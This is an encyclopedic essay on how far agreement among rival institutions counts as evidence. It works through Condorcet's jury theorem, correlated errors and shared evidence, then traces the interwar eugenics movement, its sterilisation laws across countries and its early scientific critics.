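# Mistaken consensus across independent institutions: eugenics, long-lived scientific errors and competing AI developers

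## When is agreement among many institutions evidence that they are right?

A consensus is agreement among most of the recognised experts or institutions in a field. It is mistaken if the claim they agreed on later proved false or unjustified, on grounds that nearly everyone now accepts. The leading historical case is eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children, which won support in rival universities, countries and political parties between the world wars. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have long studied the general question of how much the agreement of several judges should count. They mostly wrote about juries and voters, but their results apply equally to laboratories, health authorities and companies.

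Agreement among rival institutions is good evidence that they are right only if their errors are related in a particular way. Institutions can compete fiercely without meeting this condition, and rivals have agreed on falsehoods for decades at a time. People usually trust a claim more when rivals agree on it, which is sensible because rivals have some reason to reject each other's mistakes. A university that competes with another for students and grants gains something by showing that the other is wrong, and a government has little reason to repeat a hostile neighbour's errors. When they agree anyway, the easiest explanation seems to be that their shared view is true.

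### Two kinds of independence

Suppose a news agency reports that a minister has resigned, and eight newspapers print its story the next morning. The papers have organisational independence, meaning that they have separate owners, staff and budgets, and no editor takes orders from another. But if the agency got the minister's name wrong, all eight papers are wrong, and a reader learns no more from all eight than from one. The papers lack evidential independence, which institutions have when, given the truth of the matter, an error by one does not make an error by another more likely. Their mistake is a shared error, the same mistake made by several organisationally independent institutions. The agency's report is the common cause, a source that several institutions use and that can mislead them all.

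Independence "given the truth of the matter" means that one source's error does not make another's more likely. Two good weather forecasters will agree on most days because both are following the weather, so their agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are linked. Their errors are linked if they tend to go wrong on the same days. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, illustrate this with a thought experiment. An observer knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit. If the jurors' errors were independent, this would not help the observer predict the eleventh vote. But it helps a great deal, because ten wrong votes suggest that the evidence in the courtroom was badly misleading, and the eleventh juror heard the same evidence.

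People who never influence one another can still make correlated errors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). A secret ballot stops one vote from affecting the next, but it doesn't remove influences that act on all the voters at once. Some of these influences are pieces of evidence, such as a witness report. Others shape how people see the evidence, such as a common language, a common method, or a hypothesis that everyone in the field takes for granted. Even a hot, noisy room can correlate errors if it makes everyone in it think worse. These correlations are usually positive, so one voter's error is a sign that others have erred too.

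### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. His theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right the more members there are (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

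A coin that lands on the correct answer slightly more than half the time illustrates the reasoning. One toss is weak evidence, but over a thousand tosses the share of correct ones will be close to that rate, so the majority will almost certainly be correct.

If each institution is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority view among three is right about 78% of the time, among nine about 90%, and among 25 about 98%. The majority does better than any single institution because institutions tend to be wrong on different questions, so those that are right usually outvote those that are wrong.

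The same assumptions can be used to calculate how much an observer should learn from agreement. Suppose each institution is right 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. It endorses a true claim with probability 0.7 and a false one with probability 0.3, so its endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 7/3. Someone who starts at even odds and hears five independent endorsements should end up at (7/3)^5, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of nearly 99%. If one institution examined the question and the other four copied it, the five endorsements count as one, and the odds are 7 to 3, a probability of 70%.

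The difference between independent and copied endorsements matters most for claims that were unlikely to begin with. If the odds are 20 to 1 against a claim, five independent endorsements bring them to roughly 3.5 to 1 in favour, whereas one endorsement and four copies of it leave them at more than 8 to 1 against. An observer who mistakes the copies for independent work will therefore believe a claim that is still unlikely to be true.

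In this model, the strength of a verdict from independent institutions depends only on the margin between the two sides. Nine independent institutions that split seven to two give the same odds, 69 to 1, as five that all agree. A unanimous field whose members all rely on one source can be weaker evidence than a divided field whose members are independent.

### Errors that are partly correlated

Outright copying is the extreme case of dependence. Most institutions do some work of their own but also rely on something others also rely on, so their errors are partly correlated. Error correlation measures how strongly one institution's errors predict another's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

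For judges who estimate a quantity, such as a temperature or a death rate, there is a neat way to express what correlation costs. Let n judges each make errors of the same typical size that come out at zero on average, and let every pair of them have the same error correlation r. Write s² for the variance of one judge's error. The variance of the error in their average is then s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With m uncorrelated judges it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

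n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of judges is the number of uncorrelated judges whose average would be as precise as that of the actual, correlated ones. For n judges whose errors have a correlation of r, it is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), so nine judges with an error correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 9/5, or 1.8. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because as n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 when the correlation is 0.5.

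The result goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which called such upper bounds "remarkably low". If anything, the formula is too optimistic, because it assumes that the judges share no bias. If all of them are too high by the same fixed amount, their average is too high by that amount as well.

Experts' judgments can be highly correlated. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu collect correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 from medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 from economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 from sports forecasting. They also describe a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. The average correlation between forecasters was 0.60. According to the formula, thirteen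 forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

That figure needs careful interpretation because a correlation between forecasts is not a correlation between errors. Good forecasters resemble one another partly because they all follow the truth, and two perfect forecasters would correlate at 1 with no errors to share. A related result, which Broomell and Budescu take from work by Hogarth in 1978, does use the correlation between judgements directly. It defines a judge's skill as the correlation between their judgements and the truth. The skill of the group's average then equals the typical member's skill multiplied by the square root of the effective number, which is calculated from the correlation between members' judgements. Nine experts with a skill of 0.5 who correlate with one another at 0.5 reach about 0.67 together. Nine weaker experts with a skill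 of 0.4 reach about 0.74, because they correlate with one another at only 0.2.

Experts who use different methods may still reach very similar conclusions when they rely on the same data. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's opinion is a weighted average of the available indicators, plus some random noise. Suppose two analysts who have never met look at the same two unrelated indicators. One gives the first indicator two thirds of the weight and the other gives it one third, so they disagree about which matters more. Leaving noise aside, their opinions still correlate at 0.8. If the two indicators themselves correlate at 0.5, as indicators of the same thing often do, the correlation between the analysts' opinions rises to 0.93.

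### When a majority can still be trusted

The effective number describes the precision of an average, not the chance that a majority of yes-or-no verdicts is correct. Mild correlation is less serious for the majority's accuracy. Dietrich and List report that in models like the one in Krishna Ladha's 1992 paper on correlated votes, Condorcet's conclusion still holds if the votes are not too highly correlated. The majority's accuracy still approaches certainty as the group grows, but more slowly. However, Kaniovski (2008) found that in one such model, enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it less accurate up to a certain size, after which adding members helps.

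A majority can be reliable even when the effective number is low. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all questions are easy and every institution gets them right 95% of the time, while the other half are hard and every institution gets them right 55% of the time. Errors cluster on the hard questions, which produces a correlation of about 0.21 and keeps the effective number below five, however many institutions there are. Yet the majority of a large enough group will be right on nearly every question, because each institution is more likely to be right than wrong even on the hard ones.

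There are surely some questions on which something misleads every institution. If each institution is right only 40% of the time on such a question, a majority of nine is right about 27% of the time, and adding more institutions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a fundamental tension between Condorcet's two assumptions, that judges are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument in more detail. Independence is plausible only if we hold fixed everything that influences all the judges together. But we then have to consider circumstances that include lying witnesses and faulty tests, and in those the judges are no longer more likely to be right than wrong. We can defend either assumption by choosing how to describe the case, but it is very hard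 to defend both under the same description.

### The cap that shared evidence sets

Dietrich and List formalised this difficulty in a theorem. In Condorcet's model, each vote responds directly to the truth, as if every juror had inspected the crime scene separately and found a different clue. In theirs, the truth produces evidence, and the votes respond only to that evidence. In their example of how this can go wrong, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. A perfectly competent juror whose only evidence is the hair will vote to convict.

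They therefore separate two probabilities that Condorcet combines into one. One is the chance that the evidence is not misleading, meaning that an ideal observer who interpreted it as well as possible would reach the truth. The other is the chance that an individual juror interprets it as the ideal observer would, which they assume to be above one half. As the jury grows, the majority becomes practically certain to reach the best interpretation of the evidence, so its chance of being correct approaches, but does not exceed, the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

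Suppose the shared evidence points to the truth in 80% of cases, and each institution interprets it correctly five times in six. An institution is then right if the evidence is good and it reads it correctly, or if the evidence is misleading and it misreads it. This gives each institution an accuracy of 70%, the same as in the earlier calculation, so the two results can be compared directly.

| Number of institutions, each right 70% of the time | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared evidence |
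|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | just under 80% |
| Without limit | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

An outsider could not tell the two columns apart from one institution's record alone, and the difference is still slight at three institutions. When institutions share evidence, the first nine provide most of the possible benefit, and going from nine to 25 adds less than one percentage point.

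The odds behave in the same way. If they start even, one endorsement in this example raises them to 7 to 3, as before. Five unanimous endorsements raise them to almost exactly 4 to 1, and a million would raise them no higher than 4 to 1, because that is the ratio of good evidence to misleading evidence. Dietrich and List point out that if a criminal court requires a 95% probability of guilt, and the shared evidence cannot support that probability, then even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough to convict.

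Agreement still has some value under the theorem. When many institutions read the same evidence, they correct one another's mistakes in interpreting it, which in the example raises the chance that the majority is right by nearly ten percentage points. Sharing evidence can also make each institution's judgment better. If nine institutions worked in isolation and each was right only 60% of the time, their majority would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 79% for the nine better-informed institutions that share evidence. A field in which everyone reads everyone else's papers may therefore be right more often than one in which nobody does. But when it is wrong, it will tend to be wrong everywhere at once, and nobody will be able to tell from the number of institutions that agree.

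Institutions might get round the cap by gathering new evidence instead of reinterpreting the old. If each laboratory runs its own experiment, each adds information, and Condorcet's optimism has some basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as perhaps the only case in which a crowd could be infallible, but then questions it. Several doctors may each test a patient for a virus, but some peculiarity of the patient's body may spoil every test. Chemists who separately test a liquid for a certain molecule may all get the wrong answer because the liquid is too acidic for the test. Repeating a test protects against a common cause of error only if the repetitions differ with respect to that cause, and it may not be at all clear what the cause is until the error is discovered.

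Anyone can count the universities, governments or companies that hold a view, and check that they have different owners and would gladly expose one another's mistakes. Whether their errors are independent has to be established separately, by tracing where each institution got its data, methods and assumptions, or by comparing their past mistakes to see whether they were wrong about the same questions. For example, if eight rival newspapers report the same statement from a ministry, a reader would have to ask them whether each sent its own reporter or all relied on one news agency.

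## How widely was eugenics accepted between the world wars?

Francis Galton, an English scientist and half-cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He believed that ability ran in families, and that people could improve the human stock deliberately and more kindly than natural selection did. His followers wanted couples of good heredity to have more children, which they called positive eugenics. They also supported negative eugenics, which meant preventing people they judged unfit from having children, chiefly by confining them in institutions or sterilising them.

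The eugenics movement grew from the 1880s and peaked in the 1920s, according to Levine and Bashford's (2010) *Introduction* to *The Oxford Handbook of the History of Eugenics*. They are most astonished by how many nations and cultures had similar eugenic practices, rather than by the Nazi version.

The case for negative eugenics combined factual claims about heredity and birth rates, an inference that sterilisation would improve the population, and a moral claim that the state may decide who has children. Many people accepted one of these without the others, so the extent of agreement varied between them.

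### What eugenicists claimed, and where they were wrong

Eugenicists held that "feeble-mindedness", their term for low intelligence, was a single inherited condition. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett told an international congress in 1912 that feeble-mindedness followed the simple rules of inheritance that Gregor Mendel had found in peas. William Castle, a Harvard zoologist, taught that inherited feeble-mindedness caused most crime, prostitution and poverty.

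But the label "feeble-minded" covered far too much to be one condition. The best-known example is Carrie Buck, a poor young woman in Virginia who became pregnant after a relative of her foster family raped her. Officials declared her feeble-minded because she was pregnant and unmarried, but according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's eugenics era* she was not. Intelligence tests were not much more reliable. In 1917 the US Army gave 1.75 million men a test devised by the psychologist Robert Yerkes. It classed more than 47% of the white men, and an even larger share of the black men, as feeble-minded. Shares that high probably reflect a fault in the test, which included a question about what the baseball player Christy Mathewson was famous for.

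Eugenicists also claimed that the unfit were having more children than the fit, so that each generation would be worse than the last. Family size seemed to differ sharply between social classes. But this would show biological decline only if poor people were poor because of their heredity, which eugenicists mostly assumed. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane pointed out in 1924 that someone would first have to find out how much of the mental difference between children of different classes was due to heredity rather than environment.

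Even if both factual claims had been true, sterilisation might have achieved little, as the American geneticist Herbert Jennings explained in the early 1930s. Many of the defects that worried eugenicists seemed to be recessive, which means that people have the condition only if they inherit the gene from both parents. People who inherit it from one parent are healthy carriers who can still pass it on. No test at the time could identify carriers, so sterilising everyone who had the condition would still have left many people able to pass on the gene. Geneticists went on to argue about how slowly the condition would then decline.

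Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave the most famous statement of the moral claim in the 1927 ruling *Buck v. Bell*. The DNA Learning Center's *Buck vs. Bell Supreme Court Decision (3)* reproduces the passage, in which he argued that a state that can ask its best citizens to die for it can ask "lesser sacrifices" of those who already drain its strength. No experiment could refute this argument. It is mistaken in the sense that most people now think it unjustified, because they believe doctors need a person's free consent to sterilise them. Later Supreme Court opinions have all but overturned the ruling, according to the encyclopedia article *Buck v. Bell*.

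People could also hold the moral claim without the science, so correcting the genetics would not have been enough to end a policy like Sweden's sterilisation law. In 1944 the Swedish researcher Gunnar Dahlberg measured members of the *tattare*, an itinerant group that many Swedes regarded as a biological threat, and found no difference between them and other Swedes. He concluded that the racial arguments were wrong. But *A Brave New World* (Lucassen, 2010) reports that he also thought social grounds for intervention were at least as important as biological ones, and that the authorities continued to treat the sterilisation law as applying to "antisocial" people.

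### Universities and scientific societies

In the United States, eugenics was an ordinary university subject. By 1928 it was a topic in 376 college courses, which enrolled about 20,000 students, according to Selden's *Eugenics Popularization*. Harvard, Columbia, Cornell and Brown all offered such courses. Most high-school science textbooks published between 1914 and 1948 presented eugenics as legitimate science and recommended sterilisation, segregation and limits on immigration. Some of the college courses may have criticised eugenics, so they are better evidence that it was academically respectable than that people believed in it. The textbooks are stronger evidence of belief because Selden's figure is based on their content.

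Prominent figures at these universities often supported eugenics explicitly. Two successive Harvard presidents, Charles William Eliot and A. Lawrence Lowell, backed the movement, as did Stanford's first president, David Starr Jordan, and Yale's best-known economist, Irving Fisher. In 1927, Harvard turned down $60,000 that a surgeon had left for teaching eugenics, including the surgical treatment of "defective and criminal classes". According to Harvard Magazine, however, the university mainly objected to a donor committing it to a position on sterilisation, and it continued to support eugenics.

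British geneticists had closer formal ties to the movement, though not all wanted these ties. The Eugenics Education Society, founded in London in 1907 and later renamed the Eugenics Society, campaigned for eugenic policies. The Genetical Society, a learned society for research on heredity, was founded in 1919. Its first two presidents were the former prime minister Arthur Balfour and then Punnett. Both already belonged to the Eugenics Education Society, Balfour as an honorary member.

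William Bateson, who co-founded the Genetical Society, called improving humanity a noble aim but refused to join the eugenicists. In a 1921 lecture to them, he warned that a young science might lose its independence by allying itself too closely with a cause. The Eugenics Society tried again to recruit geneticists after he died in 1926. In February 1927, five scientists who belonged to both societies wrote to the Genetical Society's members asking them to join, and a month later the Eugenics Society elected four recruits, including Edith Rebecca Saunders, the Genetical Society's surviving co-founder. The response was modest, but several leading members of a society for pure research also belonged to one that was campaigning for sterilisation. Some of the geneticists whom the campaigners cited in support were therefore members of the campaigners' own society.

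### Political parties

Eugenics appealed to people with very different politics. Its early British advocates included the Fabians, socialists who wanted gradual reform through the state. Sidney Webb, one of their leaders, wrote in 1907 that the better classes had too few children and the worse ones too many, and that the country was in danger of falling to the Irish and the Jews. By 1911 he and Beatrice Webb were arguing that the main remedy for destitution was better social conditions, though they still wanted to eliminate "bad parentage". According to Hansen and King's *Eugenic Ideas, Political Interests, and Policy Variance* (2001), upper-class conservatives and civil servants also supported eugenics.

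Some supporters of eugenics were well to the left of the Fabians. Haldane, who became a Communist, attacked the class bias of the Eugenics Education Society but believed in a socially responsible eugenics. Hermann Muller, an American socialist who later won a Nobel Prize, claimed in 1935 that within a century or two most people could have the innate quality of Newton or Lenin. That year the French Communist Party adopted almost all of the French Eugenics Society's programme.

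In Sweden, eugenics became part of the plan for a welfare state. Alva and Gunnar Myrdal, the social democrats who did most to shape that plan, published an influential book in 1934 about the country's falling population growth. They proposed state nurseries, paid maternity leave and the right of married women to keep their jobs. They also wanted to sterilise mentally disabled people, and Alva Myrdal later argued that generous benefits made this more urgent because the benefits would also help parents she considered less desirable to have children. All the major parties supported sterilisation. Some conservatives objected, and a small group of left-wing socialists accused the Myrdals of fascism, but these critics had little influence.

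German doctors, health officials and academics on the left and right supported eugenics during the Weimar Republic, the democratic period from 1919 to 1933, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Science as Salvation*. They warned that medicine and welfare were keeping the unfit alive to have children while educated couples limited their families. A growing faction linked eugenics to the supposed superiority of the "Nordic" race, and the Nazi Party absorbed these ideas during the 1920s. But around 1930 the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre Party were planning a sterilisation law in Prussia, the largest German state.

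This broad support is weaker evidence of agreement than it first appears, because the parties had different aims. The French Communists mainly wanted to prevent alcoholism and syphilis, while the Swedish social democrats wanted to protect the welfare state from people they considered unproductive. People with opposed politics could easily share the language of eugenics. Levine and Bashford quote the historian Frank Dikötter, who described eugenics as less a set of scientific principles than a modern way of talking about social problems in biological terms.

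### Countries that passed sterilisation laws

Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907. In 1927, the Supreme Court voted eight to one in *Buck v. Bell* to uphold Virginia's order to sterilise Carrie Buck. Virginia's law applied to inmates of state institutions who had a supposedly hereditary form of "insanity or imbecility" (Encyclopedia Virginia, *Buck v. Bell* (1927)). The ruling protected similar laws in about half the states. In all, doctors sterilised almost 70,000 people in the United States, about 20,000 of them in California (Teaching American History, *Buck v. Bell* (1927)).

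Europe's first sterilisation law was in force in the Swiss canton of Vaud from 1928 to 1985. Zurich carried out thousands of sterilisations in the 1930s, almost all on women from the lower social classes. Before 1933, Denmark was the only country where campaigners had won a national law, and the authorities there rarely used it.

The Nazi government passed its own sterilisation law on 14 July 1933, less than six months after taking power. The law built on the Prussian plan, which had become a draft law in 1932, but made sterilisation compulsory rather than voluntary. Its list of conditions begins with congenital mental deficiency, schizophrenia, manic depression and hereditary epilepsy (*Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases*, 1933, reproduced by German History in Documents and Images). Special courts decided each case. According to the University of Oregon, they received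 388,400 reports of people who might fall under the law in 1934 and 1935, more than a third of them from the directors of health-related institutions. About two thirds of the reports led to a hearing, and the courts approved sterilisation in the vast majority of cases.

These courts ordered the sterilisation of about 400,000 people by the end of the war. Nearly all of Germany's better-known geneticists, psychiatrists and anthropologists sat on them at some point, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Law Authorizes Sterilization for Prevention of Hereditary Diseases*. By then a dictatorship was running the programme, so their participation is poor evidence of what they would have supported freely. The Prussian plan of 1932 is better evidence because it predates the dictatorship.

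Sweden's programme ran under a democracy. Lucassen dates its first sterilisation law to 1935. A stricter law of 1941 gave more weight to "antisocial" behaviour and covered people whom officials thought unable to bring up children properly, whether or not the cause was hereditary. By the time parliament abolished the legislation in the mid-1970s, doctors had sterilised almost 63,000 people, 90% of them women. Perhaps a quarter of the operations were forced. Sweden's total was nearly as high as that of the United States, which had about twenty times as many people in 1930. The two totals are not quite comparable, because some Swedish women chose sterilisation for their health or as birth control.

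Outside the West, Levine and Bashford list Japan, Turkey and the Mexican state of Veracruz among the places whose laws permitted sterilisation. Eugenics had supporters in many other countries, although it often meant something milder. In Iran, where many experts had trained in France, it focused on hygiene and public health. Chinese eugenicists disagreed with one another about policy, and the sociologist Sun Benwen openly doubted that animal-breeding techniques could apply to humans. In India, the economist Benoy Kumar Sarkar wrote approvingly in 1936 that his country had joined a worldwide effort at "race-betterment".

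### Countries that did not

Eugenics began in Britain, but Britain never legalised eugenic sterilisation. In July 1931 a Labour MP, Major A. G. Church, asked the House of Commons for permission to introduce a bill for voluntary sterilisation. His opponents said it was aimed at the working class, and the House refused by 167 votes to 89.

The campaigners then turned to the Ministry of Health, which in 1932 appointed a committee under a senior civil servant, Laurence Brock. The committee held 36 meetings, heard 60 witnesses and unanimously recommended voluntary sterilisation in 1934. Its unanimity is less impressive because Brock regularly supported the Eugenics Society, and another key member, the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher, had advised the society on drafting its bill. The minister of health told campaigners that he saw the merit of the proposals but that the public was not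 ready, and he did not introduce a bill.

Britain's Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 allowed the authorities to keep people they called feeble-minded in institutions indefinitely. Keeping someone there throughout their fertile years prevents them from having children, and Aylward and colleagues treat the Act as an early, minor success for the Eugenics Education Society. Hansen and King say that Britain adopted no eugenic policies at all, but that is true only if we don't count confinement.

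France passed no sterilisation law either. Many French eugenicists were neo-Lamarckians, who believed that the effects of a bad environment could become hereditary. This made poor housing and disease the obvious targets, and because the French also worried about their low birth rate, these eugenicists concentrated on protecting mothers and infants. Georges Vacher de Lapouge, a French socialist who believed that only heredity mattered, had most of his readers abroad.

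The Netherlands also emphasised the environment and passed no sterilisation law. But several cities moved slum families into supervised housing where social workers taught them to live "decently", and some 400 homosexuals underwent castration between 1938 and 1969, although the authorities avoided calling this eugenics.

Catholics provided the best-organised opposition in many countries. In the encyclical *Casti Connubii* (1930), Pope Pius XI stressed the sanctity of marriage, forbade artificial birth control and condemned eugenic laws. Catholics were a small minority in Britain, but they were effective there because they worked with the labour movement. They objected to interfering with reproduction, so their opposition did not depend on whether the genetics was right.

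For the same reason, many Catholics could accept the eugenicists' view of who was unfit. Alfred Siegfried, a Swiss Catholic, opposed sterilisation but believed that the Jenisch, a travelling people, had a congenital urge to wander. The organisation he ran took some 600 Jenisch children from their parents between 1926 and 1972. The encyclical also did not stop every Catholic politician from supporting sterilisation. The Centre Party, by then acting alone, submitted the Prussian sterilisation draft in 1932, two years after the encyclical. Doctors in Argentina, a Catholic country, sterilised people for eugenic reasons although sterilisation was illegal there.

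### Why similar ideas led to different laws

Some scholars think the decisive difference was the strength of civil society, meaning the churches, trade unions and other associations that can resist a government. Dikötter, for example, contrasted Britain and the Netherlands with authoritarian regimes in Germany and China. This contrast doesn't explain why democratic Sweden sterilised so many people. Lucassen replies that civil society can be weak even in a democracy. Sweden and Norway were fairly uniform in religion, politics and ethnicity, so radical social policies met little resistance there, while Britain and the Netherlands were more divided.

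But Lucassen thinks that the kind of socialism in each country mattered at least as much. Swedish social democrats saw society as a single body. They described the nation as a "people's home", a community whose members owed it productive work, and this made it easy to see unproductive people as a disease. British socialists were more likely to think in terms of class. They blamed poverty on capitalism and suspected an attack on workers when middle-class experts said that the poor had bad heredity.

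This is a plausible account of why Labour MPs and the Swedish social democrats reacted so differently, but it is hard to test because Lucassen compares only six countries and the two explanations often make the same prediction. Sweden had an organic kind of socialism and a uniform society, and its social democrats dominated the government from 1932, so any of these might have been decisive. Germany is harder to explain, since its Social Democrats thought more in terms of class than the Swedes did but still helped to plan the Prussian law. Lucassen also concedes that the theory fails after 1945, when welfare states came closer to the organic ideal without becoming more coercive. Neither explanation accounts well for the United States, which had many churches and associations but no powerful social democratic party.

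Hansen and King compare Britain and the United States, and argue that eugenic ideas were about equally strong in both but more useful to American politicians. Albert Johnson, who chaired the House of Representatives' immigration committee, wanted to restrict immigration and commissioned studies from the eugenicist Harry Laughlin that gave him scientific-looking reasons to do so. The result was the Johnson-Reed Act of 1924, which set national quotas that favoured northern Europeans. A British minister who supported sterilisation could expect only a fight with Catholics and the labour movement. The timing was also worse in Britain, because the Brock committee reported just after Germany's sterilisation law came into force. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, since the Commons had voted down sterilisation before Hitler came to power.

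Comparing British sterilisation policy with American immigration policy has a weakness, because quotas fell on foreigners, who had no vote, and so may have been easier to pass. Hansen and King answer that the United States also passed sterilisation laws. But individual states passed them, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that campaigners also did better in Canadian provinces and Swiss cantons than with national parliaments. American campaigners could try 48 state legislatures and succeed in half of them while failing in the rest, whereas British campaigners had no other legislature to try once Parliament refused. This probably accounts for some of the difference, even if Hansen and King are right about the ideas and the politicians' interests.

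### Was it a consensus?

Eugenics had broad but never unanimous support among educated elites, and eugenic laws varied widely. Its factual claims came closest to a consensus. In the 1920s, many leading universities, government committees and reformers of both left and right took it for granted that bad heredity caused much poverty and crime, and that bad heredity was spreading. Even on these claims there were large exceptions, such as the neo-Lamarckians in France, and Aylward and colleagues describe early geneticists as "far from unanimous" about eugenics.

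There was less agreement that sterilisation was the answer. Soviet eugenicists tended to oppose it, and the French mostly preferred other measures. The moral claim was the most disputed, and Catholics, many liberals and much of the British labour movement rejected it throughout the period. So the mistaken consensus was mainly about heredity, and whether it led to a sterilisation law in a given country depended on how strongly people there opposed the other two claims.

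## What did critics of eugenics say, and why did it not settle the question?

Scientists published attacks on the eugenicists' claims about heredity years before the movement peaked. The most forthright early attack came from other eugenicists in 1913.

### A quarrel between eugenicists

In the early twentieth century, heredity researchers belonged to two hostile camps. Biometricians measured a trait in large numbers of people and calculated how closely relatives resembled one another. Mendelians looked for traits that followed Mendel's rules. Each camp had its own centre of eugenic research. Karl Pearson, a biometrician, headed the Galton Laboratory at University College London, while Charles Davenport, a Mendelian, directed the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York.

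*Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) reports that Davenport spent part of a sabbatical in London around 1900 learning Pearson's methods, and then became an editor of *Biometrika*, the journal that Galton and Pearson had founded. Davenport and Pearson later fell out, and Davenport resigned. By 1913 they had separate laboratories and funders and used different methods, and each had good reason to expose the other's mistakes.

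David Heron, a member of Pearson's laboratory, did so that year in a pamphlet about Davenport's studies of feeble-mindedness. Davenport held that the condition was recessive. If so, two feeble-minded parents have no normal version of the gene to pass on, and all their children must be feeble-minded. Davenport's data contradicted this. *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*, the Legacies of Eugenics project's summary of the pamphlet, gives 10 exceptions among 112 cases in one set of data and 15 among 22 in another. Heron also found that fieldworkers had instructions to "make a special search" for the relatives whom the theory required. The tables listed some people as having died early but also as having married and had twelve children.

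Heron wanted to protect eugenics. He wrote that people with the highest hopes for the new science were alarmed by work that might place it outside science altogether. One of his targets was the Americans' advice that "weakness should marry strength", which the Mendelian theory seemed to support. He feared that this would damage the population's heredity, because the children of such marriages would look normal and pass the defect on unseen for generations.

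Pearson continued the attack in 1914 with Gustav Jaederholm, using mental tests to argue that no sharp line separated the feeble-minded from everyone else (Legacies of Eugenics project, *Pearson and Jaederhølm (1914) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*). The historians Hamish Spencer and Diane Paul say that Heron and Pearson identified most of the errors for which these Mendelians are now notorious. In *The failure of a scientific critique* (1998), they ask why this had so little effect, and look for the answer in the social conditions that scientific criticism needs to work. One plausible reason is that Pearson had opposed Mendelian genetics for years, so Mendelians could easily attribute the criticism to that feud.

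Even if the Mendelians had accepted all of this criticism and given up the single recessive gene, the two camps could still have agreed that mental ability was mostly hereditary. Biometricians had their own evidence for that. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) describes how Galton had used the resemblance between relatives to argue that people inherit mental characteristics as strongly as physical ones. But relatives usually share a home as well as genes, and neither the Mendelians' pedigrees nor the biometricians' correlations between parents and children could separate the two. Both methods had this weakness, so a dispute over which was better was unlikely to reveal it.

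Leaders of the British movement wanted the two camps to stop fighting. In 1910 Montague Crackanthorpe, president of the Eugenics Education Society, pleaded with them to cooperate because eugenics needed both.

### Objections to the evidence

Geneticists published little criticism of eugenics before 1925. The most prominent of the critics whose writing Allen collects was Thomas Hunt Morgan, who had done much to develop the modern idea of the gene. In a 1925 book, Morgan complained that nobody could say where feeble-mindedness began and ended, or how many different physical defects might produce it. Until someone could, he argued, it was "extravagant" to claim that a single gene was responsible. He also objected to the published pedigrees of families with long histories of crime and drunkenness. These families had lived in conditions that might have ruined anyone, so their troubles might have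 passed from one generation to the next without being genetic.

Davenport had already provided an example of this confusion in 1916, when he published pedigrees that seemed to show that pellagra was inherited. Pellagra comes from a lack of the vitamin niacin, and the affected relatives had been eating the same poor diet.

In 1924 Herbert Jennings, the geneticist who later explained why sterilisation might achieve little, attacked the idea of the "unit character". Early Mendelians had assumed that each trait, such as eye colour or feeble-mindedness, had its own gene. As late as 1919 Davenport had proposed that a single gene caused the love of the sea that he saw in naval officers' families. Jennings wrote that the doctrine was dead and that the same genes could produce very different people in different conditions.

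Losing the unit character hurt eugenics less than one might expect. The British statistician R. A. Fisher, who later advised the Eugenics Society on its sterilisation bill, had already shown in 1918 that many genes acting together could account for the way relatives resemble one another in traits such as height. A eugenicist could therefore give up the idea that a single gene determined each trait and still believe, as Fisher did, that heredity mattered far more than upbringing.

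Other critics challenged the statistics. The psychologist Carl Brigham had found that immigrants who had lived longer in the United States did better on the army's intelligence tests, and he concluded that the quality of new arrivals was falling. In 1923 the journalist Walter Lippmann replied that the scores were more closely related to years of schooling. Harry Laughlin, Davenport's deputy, had told Congress that southern and eastern Europeans were overrepresented in American prisons. Joseph Gilman, a professor of business administration, pointed out that Laughlin had compared the prisons of 1921 with the census of 1910, although many immigrants had arrived in between. Laughlin had also ignored that immigrants, like prisoners, were disproportionately men. Gilman published this in 1924, the year Congress passed the immigration quotas that Laughlin's studies had helped to justify.

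In 1936, an American Neurological Association committee led by the neurologist Abraham Myerson published a long review of sterilisation. Its members found that mental illnesses were not closely enough related for a single underlying trait to explain them all. They described much of the earlier research as "entirely invalid" and singled out Davenport's group. They thought it very unlikely that single genes controlled any social or behavioural trait.

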